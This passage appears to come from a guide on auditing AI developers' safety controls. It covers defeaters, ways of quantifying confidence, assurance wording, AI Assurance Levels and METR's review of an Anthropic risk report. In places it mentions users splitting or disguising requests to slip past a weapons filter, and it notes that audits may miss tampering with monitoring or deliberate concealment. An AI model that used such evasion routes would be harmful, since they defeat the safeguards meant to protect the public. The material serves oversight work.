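|---|---|---|
| All the test requests were in English. | The auditor sent 300 requests in each of the other languages, and the filter blocked them all. | Answered |
| Suspended users can keep chatting until they log out. | The developer changed the system on July 20 to end their sessions at once, and the auditor confirmed the change. | Fixed from July 20 |
| A user could spread a forbidden request over several chats. | The auditor tried for two days without success but could not rule it out. The developer's head of safety accepted the risk until October 31. | Residual |

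The July fix doesn't change what happened from January to June, so any claim about that period that depended on suspensions taking effect immediately is still false. Marking the doubt "closed" could easily hide this.

Hawkins offers a longer list of responses. A developer can rebut the challenge, change the system or the argument, or add an argument for trusting a particular document or piece of evidence. For doubts about how people will use the system, the developer can add an argument about operation or arrange monitoring. A promise to monitor doesn't resolve a doubt, so the doubt should stay open until monitoring has produced some results.

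Bloomfield and Rushby allow a case to contain doubts if the team behind it knows about them, has examined them and has made a conscious decision about each. The ministry's team made a decision about H73 without examining it properly. An auditor who finds "Tolerable" in a hazard log should therefore ask who accepted the risk, what they knew at the time and what would make them reconsider.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for recording doubts about a case. They derived 16 criteria for a good record from 46 papers. The record should include how the doubt came to light, who raised it and what expertise they had, the reasons for pursuing or dismissing it, any remaining risk, and the events that would reopen the question. They tried the form on two systems but have not yet studied whether it helps other people to review a case.

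Hawkins would keep the history of answered challenges available but off the main diagram, where it would soon obscure the argument. That seems right, because an auditor can learn a lot from the doubts a developer dismissed. But a long record isn't necessarily a good sign, since a developer could fill it with trivial doubts.

### Which defeaters turn up in real cases

For their 2025 taxonomy, Gohar and colleagues searched two decades of publications for safety arguments with recorded defeaters. They ended up with only six arguments from ten papers, including their own work on small drones. They sorted the defeaters into seven categories:

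- logical fallacies
- problems in the setting where people use the system, such as human error or bad weather
- invalid or outdated evidence
- missing, wrong or ambiguous safety requirements
- weaknesses in the system's structure, such as the lack of a backup
- deliberate attacks
- uncertainty, including dangers nobody has thought of

They don't report how many defeaters fell into each category, so we can't tell from the taxonomy which kind is most common. Six arguments would be too few to rank the categories reliably anyway. The taxonomy is useful as a reminder of where to look, but they haven't yet tested it with users.

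An auditor of AI controls would need to expand the category of deliberate attacks. The taxonomy lists only one type, malicious intent, and gives the example of someone jamming a drone's radio. A weapons filter exists mainly to stop attackers, who can disguise requests, split them up, use stolen accounts or look for products without the filter.

Researchers also disagree to some extent about what should count as a defeater. Many of the taxonomy's examples are ways the system could fail, such as a battery coming loose in flight. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) summarises an objection by Graydon (2025), who distinguishes such failures from logical flaws in an argument and suggests that a generic search for defeaters may not replace ordinary safety analysis. The danger for an auditor is that a team lists 50 ways the filter could break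 but never asks whether its test results support its claim.

### How well people and language models find flaws

Assurance cases can run to hundreds of pages, and thorough human review takes a lot of time. The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case took about four person-months. Researchers have therefore tried giving some of the work to language models.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four human-written assurance cases. They used three kinds of prompt and four review criteria, and ran every combination five times, which produced 960 reviews. A human assessor then scored the reviews on scales where 1 was the best mark.

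Step-by-step instructions in the prompt made a large difference to how informative the reviews were. Average scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.05 with them and from 2.65 to 3.65 without them. The suggestions for improvement were less impressive even with the better prompts, scoring between 1.55 and 3.95 for usefulness, partly because the models criticised supporting documents that nobody had given them.

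DeepSeek-R1 did best overall. In the case for a medical infusion pump, it correctly identified a claim about preventing overdoses that had no supporting evidence. Gemini found the same gap but also reported one that didn't exist, apparently because two claims had the same label. All four models sometimes missed parts of an argument that were explicitly marked as unfinished. Some criticisms were too general to be much use. For example, one from DeepSeek-R1 was that some test logs might not support a claim if they were not comprehensive, which is true of any test log.

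The models also graded the cases, and Yu and colleagues measured how far they agreed using *kappa*, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was below zero in nine of 12 comparisons and never higher than 0.15, so a single model's grade for an assurance case is worth very little. Its list of possible flaws may still be useful, because a person can check each one and discard the mistakes. All four models are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

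Experts also disagree about which doubts are good ones. Rohlinger and colleagues used 171 defeaters that an AI had generated in an earlier study by Viger and colleagues. The defeaters concerned a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage. Two safety experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on three points: what the flaw was, where it was, and why it mattered. One of the better defeaters was that the collider case relied on a single system to detect a dangerous loss of the particle beam.

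The two experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters (56 percent) when scoring them on why the cruise-control flaws mattered. They would have agreed on about 57 percent by chance, given how often each expert used each score, so kappa was slightly negative. Kappa ranged from 0.15 to 0.44 in the other five comparisons. If two experts disagree this much about which doubts are specific and reasonable, a developer that lets one person discard the "bad" ones could easily lose some that matter.

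Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to do the scoring instead. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match with the human labels. But they trained it on defeaters that the experts had agreed about, which were probably easier to judge. The program also learned to imitate the experts' scores, so a high F1 score doesn't show that the doubts it rates highly are the ones most likely to reveal a real fault.

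Neither experiment measured how many flaws a reviewer misses, because neither used cases with a known number of flaws. An auditor could estimate this by planting flaws in a case. Suppose a colleague adds 20 flaws to a copy of the chatbot's case, and the review team finds 12 of them along with nine real ones. If the real flaws are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, the team is finding roughly 60 percent, so there are probably about 15 real flaws, and the team has missed six. If the planted flaws are easier to spot, which seems likely, the team has missed more than six.

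## Deciding how much confidence the case earns

After the search for flaws, the chatbot's developer has answered some doubts about the case, fixed the problems behind others and left a few open. The people who will rely on the audit want to know how confident the auditor is in the case, and many would like a percentage. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen ways to calculate one. The arithmetic is easy, but most of the inputs are guesses, and several of the methods give absurd answers in simple cases.

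### Two different probabilities

The auditor's confidence in a claim is separate from the level of risk stated in the claim. Suppose the developer claims that the chatbot has less than a 1 percent chance each year of helping someone carry out a serious attack. The auditor might be 90 percent confident that this claim is true, based on the strength of the case for it.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare this to weather forecasting. If a forecaster predicts sun, and such predictions have been right 19 times out of 20, the forecaster can be 95 percent confident in it. A forecast of "a 30 percent chance of rain" could also deserve high or low confidence, depending on who made it and how.

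Both numbers affect the overall risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine them like this:

R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

P(ok) is the confidence that the case is right, R(ok) is the risk if it is right, and R(not ok) is the risk if it is wrong. With 90 percent confidence, a risk of 1 percent if the case is right and a risk of 20 percent if it is wrong, the overall risk is

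0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029

or 2.9 percent a year. About two-thirds of that comes from the possibility that the case is wrong. Halving the claimed risk would only bring the total down to 2.45 percent, whereas raising confidence to 99 percent would bring it down to about 1.2 percent. The 20 percent is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because a case for safety contains little about how dangerous the system would be if the case were wrong.

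When a decision depends on the size of a risk, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend including a numerical estimate of it in the claim, so the developer has to supply evidence for that estimate.

### Logic and evidence before numbers

Assurance 2.0 has separate tests for the reasoning, the evidence, the doubts and the probability. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, treat logical soundness as the most important test. Every claim has to follow from its subclaims and side claim, and a reviewer has to be satisfied that those are true. The auditor calculates a probability only after the case has passed the other tests, because a high probability doesn't make up for a missing step in the reasoning.

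To judge the weight of evidence, it isn't enough to ask how confident the auditor is after seeing it. An auditor who was 95 percent confident beforehand and 96 percent afterwards has learned very little. One measure, from the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good, compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

log [P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)]

Suppose a filter that meets the developer's claim would pass the developer's own test 99 percent of the time. A filter that falls short of the claim would still pass 90 percent of the time, because its builders trained it on similar requests. The ratio of these two figures is 1.1, and the weight of the evidence is the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, 0.04. For a test with new attacks, the figures might be 90 and 10 percent, which gives a ratio of 9 and a weight of 0.95. A pass on the new attacks is much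 better evidence, even though a good filter is less likely to achieve it. Bloomfield and Rushby set no minimum weight, so the auditor has to choose one.

A case meets the standard for doubts when it is *indefeasible*, meaning that people have examined every credible objection thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that could change the decision.

### The product and the sum of doubts

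Suppose a claim depends on several components that all have to be true, and the auditor's confidence in them is p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. If the components are independent, confidence in the claim is their product:

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If they might be connected, the auditor can add up the doubts instead. The doubt about a component is one minus the confidence in it, and confidence in the claim is at least

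1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

This minimum holds however the components are connected, although Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that it needs independence.

They applied both rules to a small part of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. The claim was that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. Three subclaims divide up the week, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down. Each subclaim has its own evidence and side claim, and a further side claim is that no time is lost between the steps, which makes seven components in all. With invented confidence levels between 60 and 90 percent, the product rule gave about 17 percent, and the sum-of-doubts rule gave a figure below zero, which they rounded up to zero.

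They then asked how confident the developer would need to be in each component for the whole to reach 95 percent. If all seven are equal, the two rules give

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927

7p − 6 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929

Each component therefore has to reach about 99.3 percent. The same would be true of any seven necessary components, not just those in an AI system. Barrett and colleagues judge that such confidence would be extremely hard to achieve for AI. That seems right, since one component is that executives would shut down their own product within a day. A full case could easily have 100 components, and each would then have to reach about 99.95 percent.

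These rules also give authors a reason to be less thorough. The chatbot's case for its account reviews originally had three subclaims and left out the reviewers' training. With 95 percent confidence in each subclaim, multiplying gives 86 percent for the case. Adding the missing subclaim at 95 percent fixes the argument but lowers the score to 81 percent.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed both rules, no longer recommend them for general use. In their 2025 report, they choose the rule according to how the parts of the argument fit together. The table applies their rules to three parts with confidence of 90, 85 and 80 percent.

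| How the parts fit together | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and they may be connected | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product | 61.2% |
| All are needed, and each makes the next more likely | Product, with the later parts raised to 89% and 95% | 76.1% |
| Each covers a different share of the possible circumstances (50, 30 and 20 percent) | Weighted average | 86.5% |
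| Each supports the whole claim independently | Product of the doubts, taken from 1 | 99.7% |

The choice of rule can matter more than the inputs. The weighted average makes sense if only one of the circumstances will arise, but a claim about every language the chatbot supports is true only if all its parts are true. The chance of that can't be higher than confidence in the weakest part, which is 80 percent here.

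When Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the seven-day example, they decided that multiplying the confidences was the right rule after all, because each step depends on the one before. The three subclaims give a combined confidence of about 22 percent, even without counting the side claim that joins them.

### Several lines of argument

Suppose the auditor has two arguments that the filter meets its claim, one based on the filter's record against new attacks and the other on a search through six months of conversations for dangerous requests it missed. The auditor is 90 percent confident in each. If the arguments are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so together they justify 99 percent confidence.

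But suppose both lines rely on the same expert's list of the kinds of dangerous request. If the auditor is 95 percent confident that the list is complete, the total falls to 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94 percent. A third line at 90 percent that used the same list would raise the total only to 94.9 percent, and adding more such lines could never raise it above 95 percent. Asking another expert to check the list would be more useful.

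Two lines may fail in the same circumstances even if they share no obvious assumption. If they always failed together, two lines at 90 percent would justify no more confidence than one.

Bloomfield and Rushby's rule can lower confidence too much when two methods may not be independent. In their example, testing at 95 percent and an analysis of the program's code at 90 percent combine to give 99.5 percent. They then multiply by 90 percent confidence that the two methods are different enough, which leaves 89.5 percent, less than testing gives alone. If the only doubt is whether the methods are independent, the auditor should disregard the weaker one and keep the confidence that the stronger one gives.

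### Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows showing which facts affect the probability of others. Each fact has a table of probabilities that depend on the facts pointing to it. When someone enters a test result, software uses Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities of the other facts.

A network can include the shared list. Suppose the auditor starts with 50 percent confidence in the filter and 95 percent in the list. A good filter always passes. A bad one passes each of the two checks 10 percent of the time if the list is complete, and always if it isn't. A bad filter will therefore pass both with probability 0.95 × 0.1² + 0.05 = 0.0595. After two passes, confidence in the filter is

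0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.0595) ≈ 0.94

An auditor who treated the checks as independent would have got 0.98.

Large networks need many such probabilities, and mistakes are hard to spot. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report, a faulty system passes its tests 5 percent of the time if the oracle is sound and 30 percent of the time if it isn't. They give the overall chance as 33.07 percent, which is impossible because it must lie between 5 and 30. They do warn that they made up the inputs and that the relationships matter more than the values.

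*Dempster-Shafer theory* separates ignorance from disbelief. An assessor divides a total of 1 among "true", "false" and "could be either", for example 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. *Belief* in the claim is 0.6. Its *plausibility* is 1 minus the belief that it is false, or 0.9. To combine two independent sources by Dempster's rule, the assessor multiplies each number from one source by each number from the other, discards the products that pair "true" with "false", and scales up the rest to total 1. Two sources with the numbers above give a belief of about 0.82 and a plausibility of about 0.92.

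Discarding contradictions seems a poor practice for an auditor, who ought to investigate them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the theory is a plausible way to weigh evidence but think it represents a case's reasoning poorly. They also note that researchers have proposed many competing rules for combining sources.

### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 published methods. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related approach, and one used weighted averages. Where they could, they reproduced a method's worked example, then altered it to see whether the answer stayed sensible.

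Nine of the 12 methods gave implausible answers. The other three weren't tested, because two had no example that could be reproduced and the third had one that was unsuitable for making counterexamples.

In six methods, good evidence about some matters could hide missing or contrary evidence about others. In one altered example, strongly negative evidence on one of 21 hazards lowered the overall safety score only from 0.80 to 0.77, which was still enough to pass. Three methods were sensitive to how the analyst had divided up the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the 21 hazards into one, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.08, though the system and the evidence were the same.

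Three methods had faults of their own. In one, confidence that the list of hazards was complete could fall from 85 percent to 0.1 percent while confidence in safety fell only from 89 to 86 percent. In another, answering yes to a question about whether there was information on the staff's competence raised confidence, so records proving that two engineers were incompetent would have raised confidence in their work.

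A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not how often. But the evidence in favour of the methods was thin. Most had only a worked example, one had an experiment with 31 master's students, and one had a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody could yet justify relying on any of the methods to decide whether to put a critical system into use.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these failures because they check the logic first. An auditor with 0.1 percent confidence in the list of hazards would reject the case before calculating anything. Checking the logic first deals with the extreme examples, but it helps less with a subclaim at 70 percent, which one auditor might accept as true and another might not. Graydon and Holloway also showed that two subclaims at 95 and 50 percent average 72.5 percent, but that splitting the stronger one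 into ten, each at 95 percent, raises the average to 90.9 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, but a developer that needed a better score might split its subclaims this way.

### Using the exercise without trusting the number

Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can get credible numbers but think that trying to produce them improves a case. In the seven-day example, they compared the doubt that attacks might go unnoticed for weeks with the doubt that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. With their invented figures, answering the first would raise confidence from 17 to 25 percent, while answering the second would raise it only to 20. That is a reason to investigate detection first, and it could be a good one even if all three percentages are wrong.

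This defence is plausible but untested, since Barrett and colleagues did not compare cases prepared with and without the exercise. Other researchers interviewed 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and only one had a positive view.

Avoiding numbers has its own dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which American officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. They also mention the *Challenger* disaster as a case where numbers misled people. Managers relied on estimates that understated the risk, while engineers were seriously worried about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold.

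An auditor can get much of the benefit with little effort by having three team members independently write down their confidence in every side claim, then discuss the claims they disagree on most. The numbers can stay in the working papers.

### Asking experts and language models for probabilities

Researchers often get these probabilities from a *Delphi* panel. Experts make separate estimates, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a version in which the experts also discuss their first estimates. A three-round study typically takes three or four months, so researchers have tried using language models as the experts.

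Barrett and colleagues set up a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with roles such as economist or futurist. To check the panel, they had it forecast 100 events whose outcomes were already known but came after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities matched the outcomes better than those from the forecasting site Metaculus. The panel then estimated how likely it was that eight doubts about the cyber template were justified. Seven of the eight estimates were between 62 and 73 percent, and the estimates changed little when the team repeated the exercise. But 50 copies of one model share the same blind spots, so their answers can be consistent and still wrong.

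Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, ran a more demanding test. They hid AI systems' scores on three hacking benchmarks one at a time and asked panels of five simulated experts to predict each hidden score from the others. Panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

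The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges they gave contained the true score only 39 to 80 percent of the time. Giving the experts different personalities made little difference. In another task, experts who used the same model were 0.5 points apart after discussion, while experts with the same personality but different models were 4.4 points apart. An auditor who tries this should therefore use several models and look at their answers before they confer.

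Human panels can differ too much to be a firm standard for judging the models. Lorenz and Fritz compared two human panels that had answered the same questions about AI-assisted malware, and their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one panel. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also found that simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of human experts' on average, but warned that the simulated experts might underestimate total risk. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought simulating experts was promising but saw checking the results against the truth as a key unsolved problem.

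The answers to an auditor's questions are also harder to check than benchmark scores. For example, nobody has a table of results for predicting whether a particular company's executives would shut down a profitable product.

### A decision without a single number

An auditor can reach a conclusion without adding anything up, by applying the standard of indefeasibility. For each open doubt, the auditor assumes the worst credible answer and asks whether the conclusion would still be true. If it wouldn't, the auditor has to find more evidence, narrow the conclusion or withhold it. If it would, a named person can accept the doubt in writing, with a reason and an expiry date.

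For the conclusion that the filter blocked at least 99 percent of dangerous requests from January to June, the list might look like this:

| Open doubt | Would the worst answer change the conclusion? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A user could spread a forbidden request over several chats | Yes, because the claim covers disguised requests | The auditor limits the conclusion to requests made within one chat |
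| The expert's list may leave out a kind of dangerous request | Yes | Another expert writes a list without seeing the original, and the auditor tests anything new |
| The history of the filter's settings has a 12-minute gap in March | Probably not, because that is about 0.005 percent of the period | The auditor accepts the gap and records why |

The auditor then has to consider the accepted doubts together. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that ten minor concerns might be tolerable when a hundred would not be. Here even ten could be too many, because 300 clean tests only just support the 99 percent claim, and a few more gaps in the history could change the auditor's conclusion.

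The auditor decides whether to accept doubts about the evidence, such as the gap in the history, and the developer decides whether to accept the risk of keeping the chatbot online. The developer's head of safety has already accepted the risk of split requests until October 31. But that decision is not evidence that the filter blocks such requests, so the auditor still has to leave them out of the conclusion.

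## Reporting the conclusion and keeping it current

The chatbot's auditor now has to write a conclusion for people who haven't seen the evidence, many of whom will read only the first sentence. Accountants use standard wording so that readers can tell how much work is behind a conclusion. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) sets their international rules for subjects other than company accounts and allows two levels of assurance.

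### Limited and reasonable assurance

An auditor giving *reasonable assurance* does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states an opinion directly. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they came across anything suggesting that the claim is materially wrong. An error is *material* if it is large enough to affect readers' decisions.

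At the limited level, an auditor may rely more on questioning staff and comparing figures, and less on testing controls. But if something looks wrong, they must keep investigating until they know whether the claim is likely to be materially wrong. They also can't use looser criteria than at the higher level.

Limited assurance ranges from an increase in readers' confidence that is "clearly more than inconsequential" to just short of reasonable assurance. An auditor who had done very little work could truthfully write that nothing had come to their attention. ISAE 3000 therefore requires the auditor to summarize the work and warn readers that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

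Suppose the auditor of the account reviews decided in advance that failures in more than 1 percent of accounts would be material. They compared the times of all 12,000 flags and reviews, and checked 59 randomly chosen conversations against the reviewers' notes. They found no problems. A limited conclusion might read:

> Based on the work described here, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer's statement about its account reviews from January 1 to June 30, 2026 is materially wrong. We compared the logged times for all 12,000 flagged accounts and checked 59 conversations. This work provides substantially less assurance than a reasonable assurance audit would.

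A clean sample of 59 can't rule out that reviewers left almost 5 percent of conversations unread, so it doesn't support a direct opinion with a 1 percent limit. For that, the auditor would need a clean sample of at least 299, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. They should also test whether the log is reliable, for example with planted accounts. If all of this went well, the reasonable conclusion might read:

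> The developer claims that a trained reviewer read the flagged conversation and recorded a decision within 24 hours of every flag on the public chatbot from January 1 to June 30, 2026. In our opinion, this claim is fairly stated in all material respects. We treated failures in more than 1 percent of accounts as material. We did not examine whether the reviewers' decisions were right.

The phrase "in all material respects" allows up to 120 failed reviews here. The auditor should print the 1 percent limit, because many readers would otherwise take "every" literally.

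This conclusion overstates the same evidence:

> We confirm that the developer's safeguards are effective and keep the public safe.

| Wording | Fault |
|---|---|
| "confirm" | Even with reasonable assurance, the auditor may be wrong. |
| "the developer's safeguards" | The auditor examined one control on one product. |
| "are" | The evidence stops at June 30. |
| "effective" | The auditor checked that the reviews took place, not that they stopped dangerous users. |
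| "keep the public safe" | Nobody estimated the remaining risk or compared it with a limit. |

An auditor can give different levels of assurance on different controls in one report. For the chatbot, it would make sense to give reasonable assurance on the account reviews and limited assurance on the filter, because the auditor can check the reviews against records but can't list every request an attacker might try.

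### Four possible outcomes

If the auditor finds no material problem, the conclusion is *unqualified*, or "unmodified" in ISAE 3000. Otherwise, the type of conclusion depends on whether the claim is wrong or the evidence is missing, and on whether the problem is *pervasive*. A problem is pervasive if it is not confined to particular parts of the claim, or if the parts it affects make up a substantial proportion of the claim.

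| Outcome | When the auditor gives it | Example from the account reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The auditor has enough evidence and found no material problem. | The auditor found no missing, late or unread reviews. |
| Qualified | Part of the claim is wrong or lacks evidence, but the problem is not pervasive. | The queue failed for one weekend and 132 reviews were late. The developer's statement is fair "except for" that weekend. |
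| Adverse | The claim is wrong, and the problem is pervasive. | Reviewers closed most accounts after ten seconds without reading the conversations. |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence, and the possible effects are pervasive. | The developer deleted the review records at the end of every month. |

The developer claims that its weapons filter blocks disguised requests, but the auditor couldn't rule out that a user might get one past the filter by spreading it over several chats. If the developer keeps its claim, the auditor should qualify the conclusion. If the developer narrows the claim to requests made within one chat, the auditor can give an unqualified conclusion about the same filter on the same evidence. This is another reason to print the original claim beside the narrower one.

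In a disclaimer, the auditor expresses no conclusion, so readers shouldn't treat it as a finding that the control failed. A developer that expects an adverse conclusion therefore has a reason not to produce its records. ISAE 3000 partly guards against this by requiring an auditor who lacks evidence but knows the claim is materially wrong to describe both problems. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason.

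The auditor may also withdraw from the audit, if the law permits. Outsiders might then never learn of the audit unless the developer had announced it at the start.

### AI Assurance Levels

Readers can't tell from accountants' two levels of assurance how much access an AI auditor had, or whether the auditor could have caught a developer that was lying. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

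| Level | Duration | Typical access | Methods | What the auditor cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; written statements from the company | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks; interviews with key staff | Abilities that take skill to bring out; staff departing from written procedures; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
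| AAL-2, moderate | Months, at least | Some model internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; safety cases | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive attacks; interviews across the company; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Problems in places the auditor did not sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of every model; training data; all relevant staff and decisions; internal messages about safety | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware suppliers |
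| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several separate audit teams; logs that reveal tampering | Hardware checks, including taking samples apart; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Completely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-2, the chatbot's auditor would probably notice ten-second reviews but could miss a second chatbot that the developer had kept secret. The level describes the audit, not the developer, so an auditor could also conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. AAL-1, the lowest level, is called limited assurance. This name may cause confusion because, as Brundage and colleagues accept, such work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

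One estimate, made with "very high uncertainty", is that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

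Practice has reached roughly AAL-2, but only in places. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single month. The assessors who entered Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn have some of the access AAL-2 calls for, and some will stay for months, but each is assessing only a limited subject.

Early 2027 seems optimistic for reaching AAL-3, mainly because companies haven't agreed to its terms. AAL-3 requires that auditors have authority to examine any area of concern and that someone other than the audited company pays them, but OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope and Anthropic pays Accenture.

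### SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

Developers often already have a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Both can be useful evidence, but they cover less than most readers would assume from their names.

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives an opinion on the controls of a company that provides services to others. According to *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the criteria concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The firm judges whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the company met its own service commitments and system requirements under the criteria that apply.

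There are two types of report. In a Type 1 report, the auditor considers one date and gives an opinion on whether the company described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, usually 6 to 12 months according to Wolters Kluwer (2022), and includes the tests performed and their results.

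*What you need to know about the auditor opinion in SOC 2*, a guide from the accounting firm Keiter, gives an example of a badly designed control. Staff regularly review a list of people with access to a system, but the query that produces the list omits outside vendors. Even perfect reviews of that list would miss a vendor who shouldn't have access. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake with the list of people who can reach its model weights.

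The company can also choose whether to include its suppliers' controls in the description of its system or carve them out. If a contractor supplied the chatbot's reviewers, a SOC 2 report that carved out the contractor might leave out most of the account reviews.

A SOC 2 examination produces a report, not a certificate, as arc42's *SOC 2* points out, though companies sometimes advertise that they are "SOC 2 certified". Only the company and others who know enough about the system may use the report, so members of the public who see that claim on a website usually can't check what the examination covered.

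An organisation can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI *management systems*, which are the policies, roles and processes through which an organisation manages its AI work. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts this focus on an organisation's practices with the EU's AI Act, which covers individual AI systems and product safety. The certificate can therefore support a claim that the developer has a process for assessing risks, but not a claim that any particular model is safe.

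ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is the standard for bodies that issue these certificates. It is meant to help those bodies be competent, consistent and reliable (IEC, 2025). According to iTeh Standards, it also covers later checks on certified organisations, recertification, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. A one-off audit report lacks these useful features.

| Document | What it would establish about the chatbot developer | What it would leave open |
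|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | In the auditor's opinion, the controls in the report were suitably designed on one date. | Whether staff carried them out |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | In the auditor's opinion, those controls also operated effectively throughout the period. | Whether the filter stops weapons requests, unless the report covers a commitment to that effect |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body found that the management system met the standard. | Whether the filter or the account reviews work |

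### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviews of AI developers don't yet follow a standard form, so readers have to work out what the reviewer was vouching for. A good one to practise on is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers one part of Anthropic's February 2026 report.

Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and all less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and that AI research was a good early indicator for other fields.

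The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of the company's tests for them to be informative. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest option was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so someone who put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1 percent.

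Five of the 16 did not give that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR also worried that employees might feel pressure to give reassuring answers in follow-up conversations. It saw no sign of strong pressure here, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

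Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in this section. But the section relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published, such as internal tests and the full survey, and METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. Readers can't see evidence that a company leaves out any more than they can see a passage it redacts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), an earlier review about the same model, looked at redactions separately.

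Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information and to veto publication, but it removed nothing from METR's own text. Even an unused veto matters, because when a company has one, the public can read only the reviews that the company allows to be published.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had largely automated a dangerous field of research. This lack of reports is better evidence than the lack of complaints at Piper Alpha, since many users would have been eager to announce such a success. It is weaker evidence about research that a company keeps secret.

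METR was also unsure that ruling out full automation was enough. If a model did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, AI research could still speed up enormously.

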